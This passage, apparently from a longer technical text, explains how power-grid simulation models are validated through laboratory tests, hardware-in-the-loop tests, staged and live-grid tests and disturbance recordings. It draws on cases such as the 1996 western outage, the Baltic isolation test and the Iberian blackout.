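Most time-domain studies of large grids use phasor simulation, also called RMS simulation. It represents each alternating voltage and current by a magnitude and an angle, and assumes that the wires respond instantly to any change. Electromagnetic-transient (EMT) simulation calculates the waveforms themselves and includes the short time that currents and voltages in the wires take to respond. A phasor simulation can often use time steps of several milliseconds, while an EMT simulation may need steps of 50 microseconds or less, and therefore a hundred times as many.

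Phasor simulation works well for grids dominated by large rotating generators, whose important swings are slower than a few cycles a second, but inverter controls can react within a fraction of a millisecond. *Limitations of RMS-based Stability Assessment of Converter-based Grids* (Jane-Soneira, Stanojev and colleagues, 2026) studied a small industrial grid with one wind turbine connected through an inverter. A standard stability analysis based on the phasor model predicted that every small disturbance would die away at all the levels of demand studied. But the EMT simulation of the same grid, with no demand connected, produced a growing voltage oscillation at about 3,400 Hz.

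The phasor model couldn't have revealed the oscillation, because it leaves out the dynamics of the currents and voltages in the wires, and the oscillation came from the inverter's controls interacting with those dynamics. Jane-Soneira and colleagues, who work for the equipment maker ABB, then built a third model that kept these dynamics but described them in a frame rotating with the grid's normal wave. A steady alternating current is constant in this frame, so the usual stability analysis works, and it correctly identified the instability. They studied a single small grid and compared simulations with each other, not with measurements. Their example shows that the phasor method can miss an instability, but not how often it does so on real grids.

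*Control-Layer Interpretation of Reactive Power Recovery Limits in EMT-RMS Model Benchmarking* (2026) compares EMT and RMS models of an inverter-based plant after a series of voltage disturbances. The plant's active power output was nearly the same in both models, but its reactive power recovered differently. Planners who checked only whether the plant stayed connected and kept supplying power might miss this difference, which matters because reactive power affects whether the voltage recovers. The paper treats the EMT model as the more detailed of the two, but not as a true account of the plant. A more detailed model has more settings, and any of them may be wrong.

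*Comparative Assessment of Frequency Scans using EMT and RMS Models* (2026) reports that many grid operators still rely on phasor models because EMT simulation of large systems takes so much computing power. It argues that EMT will have to become the standard planning tool as inverters spread. How much accuracy a phasor model loses depends on the inverter. Of two designs that set their own voltage and frequency, one was easier to represent accurately at low frequencies.

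Detailed simulators are slow, which limits how well engineers can estimate the probability of rare failures. A method that needs 10,000 runs takes just over an hour at 0.4 seconds a run, but more than a year at one hour a run. Engineers can search with a fast simulator and repeat the worst cases in a detailed one, but they will miss failures that the fast simulator doesn't show, such as the 3,400 Hz oscillation. To guard against this, they can also repeat a random sample of the cases that passed. If 300 such cases all pass in the detailed simulator, then by the zero-failure bound, engineers can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the passed cases would fail there. For a grid with 50 million pairs of components, 1% could still be half a million cases.

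## Tests on real equipment and on the live grid

Even a detailed simulator reproduces only the behavior included in its model of a device. Tests on real hardware can expose differences between the model and the device, such as a wrong setting or a bug in the device's software. These tests begin in the laboratory and factory, continue at the site, and sometimes involve the whole grid. As they get closer to normal service, a mistake can affect more customers, so engineers have to apply smaller disturbances.

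### Type tests in the laboratory

A type test examines one or a few samples of a product, and the results are applied to every unit built to the same design. The standard IEEE 1547 sets the requirements for inverters on local distribution networks in the United States, and IEEE 1547.1 describes how to test them. The laboratory connects one side of the inverter to a source that imitates solar panels or a battery, and the other side to a grid simulator, a powerful amplifier that can produce any chosen voltage and frequency. The table gives examples for the most demanding of the standard's three ride-through categories.

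| Test | What the laboratory applies | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Low-voltage trip | A voltage below 50% of normal that doesn't recover | The inverter disconnects within its set time, by default 2 seconds |
| Low-voltage ride-through | A voltage between 50% and 70% of normal for 10 seconds | The inverter stays connected and keeps supplying current |
| Changing frequency | A change of up to 3 Hz per second | The inverter stays connected |
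| Islanding | Sudden loss of the grid while a local load absorbs exactly what the inverter produces | The inverter stops within 2 seconds |

The last two requirements are in tension. An inverter should stay connected through a disturbance, but it must stop supplying power if the grid is lost, because it could otherwise keep a line live while crews repair it. The islanding test is deliberately difficult because the load matches the inverter's output. Voltage and frequency therefore hardly change when the grid disappears, and the inverter has to detect the loss in some other way.

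A pass verifies that the sample inverter met the written requirements with the software and settings it had that day. It does not validate the requirements themselves. It also covers only one inverter, while a large solar farm has hundreds under a central plant controller.

Manufacturers also run shorter tests on every unit they build, mainly to catch production defects. Buyers of large equipment often attend a factory acceptance test, where the manufacturer demonstrates the actual control cabinets before shipping them. A simulator can take the place of the grid during this test.

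### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In most type tests, the laboratory sets the voltage in advance, so the inverter's response has no effect on it. On a real grid, the response changes the voltage, and the inverter then responds to the change. A hardware-in-the-loop test includes this feedback by connecting the real device to a simulated grid.

The simulator calculates the grid's voltages for one short time step and sends them to the device. It then measures the device's response and uses that response to calculate the next step. Each calculation has to finish within the time step it covers. A typical step is 50 microseconds, so the simulator has to solve its equations 20,000 times a second. This limits the size and detail of the simulated grid.

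When only a controller is under test, it exchanges low-power signals with the simulator, which also models the equipment it controls. To test a complete inverter, engineers need an amplifier that turns the simulator's calculated voltage into real power. The amplifier, the sensors and the calculation all add delay, which can make a stable circuit appear unstable.

Two resistors are enough to show why. The simulated grid is a 100 V source behind a resistance Rs, and the hardware is a real 10-ohm resistor. In each round, the amplifier applies the latest voltage V, the hardware draws a current of V/10, and the simulator calculates

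new V = 100 − Rs × V / 10.

If Rs is 5 ohms, the correct voltage is 66.7 V. Starting from 100 V, the loop produces 50, 75, 62.5 and 68.75 V, and eventually settles on the correct value. If Rs is 12 ohms, the correct voltage is 45.5 V, but the loop gives −20, 124 and −48.8 V, and the swings grow until something trips. Each round multiplies the error by −Rs/10, so the test is stable only if the simulated resistance is smaller than the real one. This is awkward because a high simulated resistance or reactance represents a weak grid, where inverters are most likely to have trouble and engineers most want to test them.

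A stable loop can still distort the result. A delay of 100 microseconds shifts a 50 Hz wave by only 1.8 degrees but a 3,400 Hz wave by 122 degrees. The delay could therefore hide an oscillation like the one Jane-Soneira and colleagues found, or create one that the real grid would not have. Engineers can stabilise the loop by filtering the measured current, but the filter also removes some of the fast behaviour they want to observe. A sensible precaution is to calculate the interface's effect beforehand and then run the test with a simple load whose correct response is known.

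Hardware-in-the-loop tests can include severe faults without endangering customers, and they run unattended. At 20 seconds each, 30,000 tests take a week. If the faults resemble those in actual use and the device handles them all, the zero-failure bound supports a claim that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ per fault, for that device on that simulated grid. The same set-up can test a neural network on the processor it will use in service, which matters because a late answer may be as harmful as a wrong one.

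### A staged generator test

Once a device is on site, engineers check its wiring, settings and communications. They then stage small disturbances and compare the plant's response with its model's prediction.

One common test concerns a generator's voltage regulator, which adjusts the current in the rotor's winding to hold the voltage at a reference value. With the generator spinning at normal speed but disconnected from the grid, engineers suddenly raise the reference by 2% and record the voltage. They then apply the same step to the model.

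In a simplified model, the gain K describes how strongly the regulator reacts to a voltage error, and T, in seconds, describes how slowly the winding responds. After t seconds the voltage has risen by

2% × K / (1 + K) × (1 − e^(−t/τ)), where τ = T / (1 + K).

If the owner's records give K = 49 and T = 5 s, the model predicts a final rise of 1.96%, with 63% of it in the first 0.1 seconds. But the recording levels off at 1.90% and takes 0.25 seconds to reach 63% of that. The final value implies K = 19, and the 0.25 seconds then gives T = 0.25 × 20 = 5 s. So the owner's records had the wrong gain but the right T for the winding. The engineers correct the gain, run the model again and check the whole curve, preferably against a second recording that they did not use for the correction.

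A small step doesn't reveal the regulator's limits. With a gain of 19, a 2% error calls for an increase in the winding's voltage of 0.38 times its normal value. A nearby short circuit that cut the generator's voltage by 40% would call for an increase of 7.6 times the normal value, which is more than the equipment can typically supply, so the upper limit would determine the response. Two models with limits of 3 and 5 times normal would fit the staged test equally well but behave differently in the fault.

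*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) describes other drawbacks. The plant has to go off line for testing, during which it burns fuel and earns nothing. Using recordings of natural disturbances instead saved one 1,100 MW nuclear plant an estimated $100,000 to $700,000 in revenue. Two testing firms can also produce materially different models of the same plant.

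The resulting models have often been inaccurate. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the north-western United States, compared models supplied by plant owners with recordings of real disturbances. In its experience, 60 to 70% of the models did not predict the plant's behaviour accurately. This figure is more than a decade old and comes from one region, but it is a strong reason not to assume that a submitted model is accurate.

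### The North American rules

Two NERC standards used to govern these checks, MOD-026-1 for voltage control and MOD-027-1 for frequency and power control. MOD-026-2, in force since April 2026, replaced both.

NERC's late draft requires owners to compare the model with measurements from at least one voltage or reactive-power event and one frequency or active-power event. Each event can be a staged test or a natural disturbance. A frequency disturbance qualifies if it reaches 0.04 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection, 0.08 Hz in the Western and Texas grids, or 0.30 Hz in Quebec. The 0.04 Hz threshold is 1/25 of the 1 Hz drop at which relays cut off customers in the earlier example. The requirements set no numerical tolerance for the match. The transmission planner sets the criteria and has 90 days to accept or reject the model.

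Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to *MOD-026-2 Updates* (Perez, 2026), a presentation from the Texas reliability body, owners don't have to comply with the new verification and validation requirements until 1 April 2029, and the regular cycle is ten years. In Perez's example, an owner who changes a plant's response in November 2026 has until April 2029, about 29 months, to submit a new model, instead of the usual 180 days. Texas grid rules or the plant's connection agreement may set an earlier deadline.

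### Raising output in steps

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) lets a new plant raise its output in stages, depending on test results. The plant may at first generate only up to a set level, called a hold point. Its owner tests the plant at that level and compares the measurements with the model AEMO used to assess the connection. Output may rise to the next hold point only after AEMO and the local network company accept the results. A 300 MW solar farm might have hold points at 100 and 200 MW.

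AEMO's modelling guidelines generally allow simulated active or reactive power to differ from the measured value by up to 10% of the total change during the test. If a voltage step makes the plant supply 30 extra megavars of reactive power, a model that predicts 34 fails. The owner then has to find out whether the model or the plant is wrong. Unlike the American deadlines, this arrangement gives the owner a strong financial reason to resolve the discrepancy quickly.

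However, a plant with limited output can still cause the grid to lose more power than the plant produces. On 20 January 2026, a 100 MW battery at Kiisa in Estonia set off oscillations on the grid during its final connection tests. pv magazine (2026) reports that both cables between Estonia and Finland tripped. The Baltic region lost about 1,000 MW, ten times the battery's rating and roughly 20% of the region's winter demand. The line between Poland and Lithuania carried twice its rated 500 MW until Baltic reserves took over.

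Elering, the Estonian grid operator, attributed the oscillation to a connected device that did not comply with grid requirements. The head of Evecon, the battery's developer, confirmed in ESS News' *Testing fault at 100 MW battery disrupts Estonia–Finland power link* that the device was at Kiisa. He said that compliance tests exist to check equipment under real conditions, and placed the main responsibility on the technology supplier, Nidec Conversion. The tests uncovered a fault, but only by disturbing the power supply of three countries. A hardware-in-the-loop test might have found it more safely if the simulated grid had included the cables' control systems.

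### Disturbing a working grid on purpose

Grid operators sometimes disturb the whole grid to measure how it responds. BPA has a braking resistor at its Chief Joseph substation in Washington state that can absorb about 1,400 MW and was built to slow nearby generators after a fault. In a test, BPA switches it on for half a second. The northern generators slow slightly compared with those further south, and the two groups then swing against each other, usually once every few seconds. Phasor measurement units across the western grid capture the swing by recording voltage and current many times a second with synchronised time stamps.

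The resistor draws only 0.7 gigawatt-seconds of energy from the grid. If the rotors hold 500 gigawatt-seconds in total, the earlier formula gives a frequency drop of about 0.04 Hz, which is too small to trouble customers.

Engineers use the recordings to measure how quickly the swing dies away, expressed as a damping ratio ζ. When ζ is small, each peak is about e^(−2πζ) times as high as the one before. At a damping ratio of 10%, each peak is 53% as high as the previous one, and at 3% it is 83% as high. If the ratio is negative, the swing grows. In the western blackout of August 1996, a swing failed to die away, which the planning models had not predicted, and over seven million people lost power.

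BPA also uses gentler probing signals. It varies the power on a direct-current line to southern California in a known pattern, by up to 125 MW in either direction in larger tests and by 20 MW or less in smaller ones. The response to a small signal is too small to see among the random changes in demand, so engineers repeat the pattern and average the recordings. Averaging 100 repetitions reduces the random part to a tenth of its original size and leaves the response unchanged.

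These methods can also test a new controller. BPA and Sandia National Laboratories developed one that adjusts the power on the same direct-current line to damp the swings. They inserted the braking resistor with the controller on and again with it off, and the swing died away faster with it on. Both tests apply the same disturbance to the same grid within a short time, so the comparison doesn't depend on a model. But damping varies with the power flows and the lines in service, so engineers have to repeat the measurement in other operating states.

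### The Baltic states run alone

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania carried out a much larger test in February 2025. Their grids had run in step with Russia's since Soviet times. To join the continental European grid instead, the three countries had to show that they could control frequency on their own. The continental operators approved the test programme in advance, according to European Interest's *The Baltic electricity system is ready to disconnect from the Russian grid*.

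Preparing to run the Baltic grids in isolation took years. *The isolated operation of the Baltic states*, by the Latvian grid operator AST, describes simulations of several demand levels, with and without the direct-current links to neighbouring grids. The study recommended which plants should run and how much reserve they should hold, and it found that summer was the most suitable season. *Baltic grids' isolated operation test put off due to risk in Kaliningrad* (The Baltic Course, 2019) reported that the operators postponed a joint test scheduled for June 2019 because Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, was planning the same kind of test.

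Lithuania proceeded in smaller steps. The grid operator, Litgrid, tested the large power plants individually. It also separated a few substations and its largest generators from the rest of the grid for about half a day to practise emergency support with Poland. In April 2023 the whole country's grid ran alone for ten hours, from 11:00 to 21:00, according to LRT's *Lithuania completes electricity grid test*.

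The joint test began at 09:09 on 8 February 2025, when all three grids left the Russian system. AST's *Baltic System Operators Conduct Planned Frequency Stability Tests* reports demand of about 3,600 MW and generation of about 3,300 MW, which implies that imports over the direct-current links made up the difference. These links carry power between grids without requiring them to run at the same frequency. The operators switched power plants on and off and watched how the frequency changed.

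Then a unit at the Elektrėnai power plant in Lithuania disconnected without warning. Elering's chief executive, Kalle Kilk, told ERR News' *Elering* that everyone in the control room felt a little anxious when the frequency dropped unexpectedly. The grid remained stable, and the unit later reconnected. The next morning, the operators deliberately changed voltages on the 330 kV network. The changes stayed within the planned range and consumers did not notice them, according to the three governments' account, *Successful synchronisation of the Baltic electricity systems* (Council of the European Union, 2025). The grids joined the continental European grid through Poland that afternoon.

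The unplanned loss was a better test than the planned ones because the operators could not prepare for it. But a single success is weak statistical evidence, since the chance of failure could still be as high as 95% at the 95% confidence level. The measurements are far more useful, because engineers who know how far the frequency fell and how quickly the reserves responded can correct their model and estimate whether the grid would survive a larger loss. Neither AST's bulletins nor the governments' account gives these figures, so outsiders can't compare them with a model.

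OSW, a Polish research institute, notes that the operators had brought nearly all of the region's power plants online that weekend. That would normally provide more inertia and reserve than on an ordinary day, when many plants stand idle because imported or renewable power is cheaper. The test is therefore good evidence that the Baltic grids can run alone after careful preparation, but weaker evidence that they would survive a sudden separation on a windy summer night.

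### Restarting from nothing

After a complete blackout, most power plants cannot restart by themselves, because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity from the grid. A black-start unit can start without the grid, using a small diesel generator, a battery or the water behind a dam. It energises an empty line, which supplies another power plant. The operators then reconnect customers in small blocks and join the restored areas.

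In a black-start test, operators disconnect a unit from the grid, start it without outside power and let it energise a dead section of the network. NERC requires this test at least once every three years. At that minimum rate, a unit takes 30 years to accumulate ten tests, and even ten successes in a row are consistent with a failure probability of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Having several units gives more protection, unless a shared problem, such as a telephone network failure, stops them all.

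The test usually ends before operators reconnect real customers, because practising that step would mean cutting those customers off first. Operators mostly rehearse the later stages on training simulators. These stages are difficult because a sudden block of demand can pull the frequency down, or a long, lightly loaded line can push the voltage up, and cause a second collapse.

The Iberian blackout of 2025 forced operators to carry out the whole restoration sequence. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that the expert panel investigating the blackout also analysed the steps of the restoration. The recommendations in the panel's final report of March 2026 include stronger operating practices, better monitoring of system behaviour, and closer coordination and data exchange between the companies involved. A test of one unit examines very few of these things, although a restart depends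 on all of them.

### Severe faults, large fleets and later changes

Nobody will deliberately cause a severe fault on a heavily loaded main line to test whether nearby plants ride through it. For inverter plants, NERC's draft relies instead on three comparisons. First, the owner provides results from a factory or hardware-in-the-loop test that compare one real inverter with its detailed EMT model in a large disturbance. Second, the owner compares an EMT model of the whole plant with measurements from a smaller event. Third, the owner compares the plant's simpler phasor model with the EMT model in a large disturbance. Only the first comparison involves real equipment under severe conditions, and it leaves out the plant controller and the other inverters. If the owner cannot obtain the test results, it may document the reason instead.

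Tests of single devices can also miss problems that arise only when many run together. The 1 GW battery fleet in the earlier example could tolerate a delay of about 0.19 seconds. Suppose it consists of ten identical 100 MW batteries, each with a delay of 0.2 seconds. One battery alone could tolerate 1.9 seconds, so each would pass the test on its own. Nine together could tolerate 0.21 seconds, so the grid would still be stable. When the tenth is connected, the frequency begins to swing without settling.

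A grid has thousands of devices of different makes, so no laboratory can assemble the same combination, and a test on the live grid covers only the equipment connected at the time. The Baltic states' test in February 2025 did not cover the Kiisa battery, which was still under construction. Eleven months later, the battery caused a loss of power equal to more than a quarter of the demand on the first day of that test, and the region relied on its new connection to Poland to make up the loss.

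Owners and manufacturers also change settings and software after a device has passed its tests. A single software update can change thousands of inverters at once, while their type-test certificates still describe the previous version. Williams explains in *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027* that regulators kept the old modelling standards among their priorities for 2026 because models of inverter plants still fail to match real behaviour. He warns that small owners in particular rely too heavily on outside firms for modelling and compliance.

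## Disturbance recordings: checking models against what the grid did

Faults too severe to stage on a live grid still happen by accident, and instruments record how the grid responds. Engineers can then simulate the same event and check whether their models reproduce the recorded response. In western North America, much of this practice grew out of the outage of 10 August 1996, when the grid broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power.

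### An outage the standard model missed

That afternoon, large amounts of power were flowing from Canada and the Pacific Northwest to California. At 15:42 a line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. The power it had carried shifted to other lines, overloading some and lowering the voltage along the lower Columbia River. Five minutes later two more lines failed, and a malfunctioning protection system began to disconnect thirteen generators at the McNary power plant, one after another. Power began to swing between north and south about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first McNary generator disconnected, the lines to California disconnected too.

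In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), all of BPA, replayed this sequence in a simulator, starting with the standard data that the region's utilities had supplied. The simulated grid survived, with its swings dying away and its voltages holding. Its frequency fell only 60% as far as the real frequency had after the McNary generators tripped.

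Another team put the standard model's damping ratio at 8.1%, which means each peak of a swing would be about 40% lower than the one before. Just before the real grid broke up, the ratio was −7.6%, so each peak was about 60% higher than the last.

Kosterev and colleagues changed five parts of the model before it matched the recordings.

| Part of the model | Standard data | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current link to Los Angeles | Two terminals with simplified controls | Four terminals with the real controls, which stopped holding the power steady when the voltage fell |
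| Secondary control | Left out | Orders to raise output at three dams |
| Governors on large steam turbines | Respond to low frequency at once | No response, because boilers can take minutes to follow |
| Voltage control on the lower Columbia | Some plant controls and limits left out | Limits on the reactive power that several plants could supply |
| Customers' demand | Constant current in the Northwest and Canada | A mixture that included motors for air conditioning and irrigation |

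With these changes, the simulated damping ratio midway through the swings was −2.6%, compared with −2.7% in the recording. Just before the break-up, the simulated ratio was −6.4%, compared with a recorded −7.6%.

Planners had left out secondary control because it acts too slowly to matter in the first few seconds after a fault. This collapse took more than a minute, and the extra power from the dams put more load on the weakened lines. A learned controller trained on the standard model would have been trained on a simulated grid whose swings died out, and more training runs on that model would not have revealed the mistake.

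### Two explanations that fit the same recording

In a discussion printed with the article by Kosterev and colleagues, Kip Morison, Solomon Yirga and Prabha Kundur of Powertech Labs reported that they had reproduced the growing swings without including motors in their model. Instead, they assumed that more of the demand drew constant power, which means it draws more current as the voltage falls. This change alone had a dramatic effect on stability.

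The two teams also recommended different remedies. Powertech's engineers blamed the grid's long-known tendency to swing between north and south, and found that adjusting the stabilisers at three power plants in southern California would have prevented the instability. Stabilisers vary a generator's voltage control to damp swings. In the Powertech model, adding a capacitor at the John Day substation improved the damping ratio only from −3.2% to −2.7%. Kosterev and colleagues thought the deeper problem was a shortage of reactive power and too much electrical distance between north and south. In their model, capacitors at John Day and two other sites would have prevented the outage.

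Kosterev and colleagues replied that Powertech had chosen its demand model to produce the swings, without regard to what customers were running. Powertech had also changed a setting on the direct-current link from 5 to 9 degrees to match the recording, with no physical reason. These are good objections, because a setting with no physical basis is unlikely to be right in the next event. But Kosterev and colleagues had no measurements of the motors either, and inferred them from the hot weather and the season.

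John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked whether the improved model also reproduced earlier recordings of generator trips at Palo Verde in Arizona. Testing the model against a second event could have helped to settle the matter, but Kosterev and colleagues said only that they would report further results from their model of the link in later papers.

Hauer added that a regional working group had reported all these modelling problems years earlier, except possibly the one with the direct-current link. Kosterev and colleagues agreed that the region's modelling groups had won approval for recommendations that nobody carried out.

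The recordings also showed a warning sign, a falling damping ratio. By Hauer's figures, it was 8.4% on the morning of the outage, 3.7% after a line tripped at 14:52, 3.5% when the first line of the final sequence tripped at 15:42, and −3.1% when the last swings began. Hauer suggested that operators use such measurements in real time to check transfer limits calculated from models. BPA has since added alarms for low reactive reserves and for excessive angles between distant substations.

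The western utilities also lowered a transfer limit by 150 MW for the summer of 1997 because their software represented the direct-current link poorly. According to Silverstein and colleagues, the regional reliability council then required baseline tests of power plants, with updates every five years. BPA began recording several generators with phasor measurement units in 1999. From 2006, the council officially accepted disturbance recordings as evidence for a plant's model.

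### Playing a recording into a plant model

The playback method checks one plant's model without simulating the rest of the grid, so errors in thousands of other models don't affect the result. During a disturbance, a phasor measurement unit at the plant's connection point records the voltage, the frequency, and the plant's real and reactive power. Engineers then force the simulated connection point to follow the recorded voltage and frequency, and compare the real and reactive power the model calculates with the recorded values.

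A mismatch between a recording and a model can come from a fault in the plant as well as an error in the model. In 2009, BPA's engineers noticed that the generators at the Grand Coulee dam had responded to a swing differently from what a trusted model predicted. They suspected that a stabiliser had stopped working, and the plant's operator confirmed it.

A close match is harder to interpret, because different settings can produce the same response. Many governors have a dead band d, a small frequency error that they ignore. If the frequency on a 60 Hz grid settles Δf below nominal, a plant rated at S megawatts with droop R raises its output by

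ΔP = S × (Δf − d) / (R × 60).

Suppose a 600 MW plant raises its output by 4.8 MW when the frequency settles 0.06 Hz low. A droop of 5% with a dead band of 0.036 Hz gives this result, and so does a droop of 12.5% with no dead band. Any dead band between zero and 0.06 Hz gives the same result when paired with the right droop.

The difference matters in a larger event. If the frequency settled 0.3 Hz low, the plant would supply 52.8 MW with the first pair of settings but only 24 MW with the other. A planner who picked the wrong pair could overestimate the plant's contribution by more than a factor of two.

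The event used to check a tuned model should therefore differ in size from the one used to tune it. In this example, a second dip of 0.07 Hz would hardly help, because the two models would predict 6.8 and 5.6 MW, and ordinary variation in the plant's output could hide the difference. The exact shape of the first recording might distinguish the models, because a governor with a dead band doesn't respond until the frequency leaves that band, but the same variation could hide the delay.

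The model of the 1,100 MW Columbia nuclear plant in Washington state is one of the better-tested ones. Engineers built it from recordings of four disturbances, then verified and recalibrated it with ten later ones. Fourteen events are far more than most plants have. But an event used for recalibration is no longer an independent test, so the model has fewer than ten independent tests.

As in a laboratory type test, the plant's response cannot change the voltage, so playback may miss an instability that arises between the plant and the grid. A unit that reports 60 measurements a second also cannot show an oscillation faster than 30 Hz, and the oscillation that Jane-Soneira and colleagues found in simulation was at about 3,400 Hz.

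Demand is the hardest part of the grid to check this way. A recorder at a substation measures the combined demand of thousands of customers, and the mix changes with the weather and the hour. Kosterev (2013) said that engineers could tune a demand model to reproduce past events accurately, but that it would predict future ones "only in principle, and not in detail". He added that the response of some equipment depends on the exact point in the voltage wave at which a fault begins, which standard phasor recordings do not contain.

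### Checking the model of the whole grid

Accurate plant models can still combine into an inaccurate model of the grid, so planners also compare simulations of the whole grid with real events. The western council formally studies every major disturbance this way. When generators producing 1,700 MW tripped in Arizona on 4 July 2012, the council's model could not closely predict the frequency or the extra flow on a major transmission route. The match improved after engineers corrected the data for governors, which were still a source of error sixteen years after the 1996 outage.

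NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025) traces the national rule to an earlier FERC order, which required simulations of actual events and changes to any model that was not accurate enough. Under the 24-month rule in NERC's standard MOD-033, every planning coordinator, the organisation responsible for an area's planning model, must compare the model's steady flows and voltages, and its response to a local disturbance, with what happened on the grid.

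The standard sets no numerical tolerance. Each planning coordinator writes its own guidelines for which differences are unacceptable and how to resolve them. This is partly reasonable because a good match means something different for a frequency dip than for a voltage swing. But a planner can choose a tolerance that fails to distinguish a growing oscillation from a decaying one. Suppose an oscillation on the grid has a damping ratio of −1% and the model predicts 1%. The second peak is about 106% of the first on the grid and 94% in the model, so the model would pass with a tolerance of 15%. After twenty cycles, the real oscillation has grown to 3.5 times its original size and the simulated one has shrunk to 28%.

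A planner who checks one disturbance every 24 months has only five results after ten years. Even if the model passes all five, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate for such events is 45%. The grid will also have changed over those ten years.

FERC approved the third version, MOD-033-3, in the same order as MOD-026-2. NAES, an industry contractor, dates the order to 19 February 2026. The new version requires planners to include inverter plants in the comparison, even those too small to register with NERC, as well as the combined effect of small generators on local networks. Grid operators must supply the measurements. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025), a draft from August 2025, gives 1 January 2030 as the deadline for fully implementing this whole group of standards.

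### Inverter behaviour missing from the models

FERC ordered these changes because inverter plants had repeatedly surprised planners. Its original directive, Order No. 901 of 2023, listed twelve NERC reports on how these plants behaved during disturbances. Three events in California and Texas show the range of causes. In each, solar plants over a wide area cut their output in response to a short circuit that protection cleared normally.

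| Event | Solar output lost | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cut fire, California, August 2016 | About 1,200 MW | Inverters misread the frequency and disconnected, or stopped supplying current while the voltage was low |
| Odessa, Texas, May 2021 | About 1,100 MW | Inverters lost track of the grid's voltage wave, disconnected on high voltage, or stopped supplying current |
| Odessa, Texas, June 2022 | About 1,700 MW, besides about 800 MW from conventional plants | Inverters disconnected on high current or a sudden shift in the voltage's angle, among other causes |

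The Blue Cut fire caused short circuits on high-voltage lines in southern California. One of them briefly distorted the voltage wave, which led many inverters to calculate that the grid's frequency had dropped below 57 Hz when it had barely changed. They were set to disconnect immediately below that frequency.

A phasor model could not have predicted this even with the correct trip setting. It doesn't represent the distorted wave that the inverters measured incorrectly, so the simulated frequency would have stayed near 60 Hz and the plants would have stayed connected. A phasor model can represent how the other inverters stopped supplying current at low voltage, but the models planners used at the time mostly left this response out.

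The planning models did not reproduce the losses at Odessa either. Some of the causes involve protection inside the inverter that acts within a fraction of a cycle, which requires an EMT model. Others involve settings that a simpler model could have included if the owners had supplied them. The second Odessa event came thirteen months after the first and was larger, so finding faults in the first did not lead to repairs quickly enough to prevent the second.

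Engineers can find such causes only if the plant has kept a recording. In its 2023 directive, FERC therefore also told NERC to require owners of registered inverter plants to install recorders and share the data with planners. The planners must use the data to validate the plants' models.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Large customers can cause the same problem in reverse. When the grid's voltage dips, a data centre protects its computers by switching them to batteries, and on-site generators can then take over. If many data centres switch during the same dip, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and its frequency and voltage rise.

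On 22 July 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centres switched to their own generators after a routine transmission disturbance, according to PJM (2026), the grid operator for a group of states between the mid-Atlantic coast and the Midwest. It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history. It affected the whole Eastern Interconnection, though PJM's control centre managed the effects safely. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing facilities, so the grid suddenly lost demand equal to nearly two-fifths of that total. PJM expects to add up to 30 GW more of these facilities by 2030.

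Six days earlier, FERC had ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for such customers by the end of the year. Until then, the reliability rules had covered generators and transmission owners, and treated data centres mostly as ordinary customers (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). NERC also had to propose criteria for registering data centres, so that the standards would apply to them directly, and to plan a second set of standards by March 2027. The first set passed its final ballot in October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026).

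*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM then submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM's filing of 16 November would, from 16 January 2027, require computing facilities of 50 MW or more to ride through specified disturbances in voltage and frequency. New facilities would have to demonstrate that they can do this before they connect, and existing ones would have a year to comply. PJM deferred limits on how fast such facilities may change their demand.

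PJM believes that these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. This is plausible, since the rules address the behaviour that caused the transfer, but no one has yet shown that the equipment can comply. Data centres may be easier to model than ordinary demand, because a few hundred large sites with known backup equipment are more like power plants than a city's air conditioners. A recorder at each site would make playback possible.

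### How the Iberian blackout unfolded

The blackout of continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years, and the first in which rising voltage drove the collapse. ENTSO-E appointed 49 experts to investigate, and they reported on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) summarises their findings.

The voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. The grid later went through episodes of oscillation, and operators followed a procedure the French and Spanish companies had agreed in advance. The procedure damped the oscillations but also reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage.

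A high-voltage line both absorbs and supplies reactive power. It absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the power it carries, and it supplies a nearly constant amount as long as it is energised. For a line with reactance X carrying power P at voltage V,

net reactive power absorbed = P² × X / V² − Qc,

where Qc is the constant supply. A typical 400 kV line 200 km long might have X = 60 ohms and Qc = 130 megavars. It absorbs about 245 megavars when it carries 1,000 MW. If the flow falls to 500 MW, the line supplies about 36 megavars instead. Something else on the grid then has to absorb the difference of 281 megavars, or the voltage rises.

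Spain had three main ways to absorb it, and all of them fell short.

Shunt reactors are coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, operators connected them by hand and had disconnected some when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of the total reactor capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

Conventional generators can adjust their reactive power to hold the voltage. Spanish rules required them to follow a reference value at least 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly generators had to respond, and those that fell short faced no economic penalty. The panel found that some did not meet the 75% rule, although it noted that a few may have been exempt.

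Renewable plants mostly ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their real power regardless of voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 megavars while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 if its output drops to 50 MW. Some plants changed output very quickly, and the panel likened the effect on voltage to that of switching a piece of grid equipment.

| Time | Event |
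|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency is falling, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
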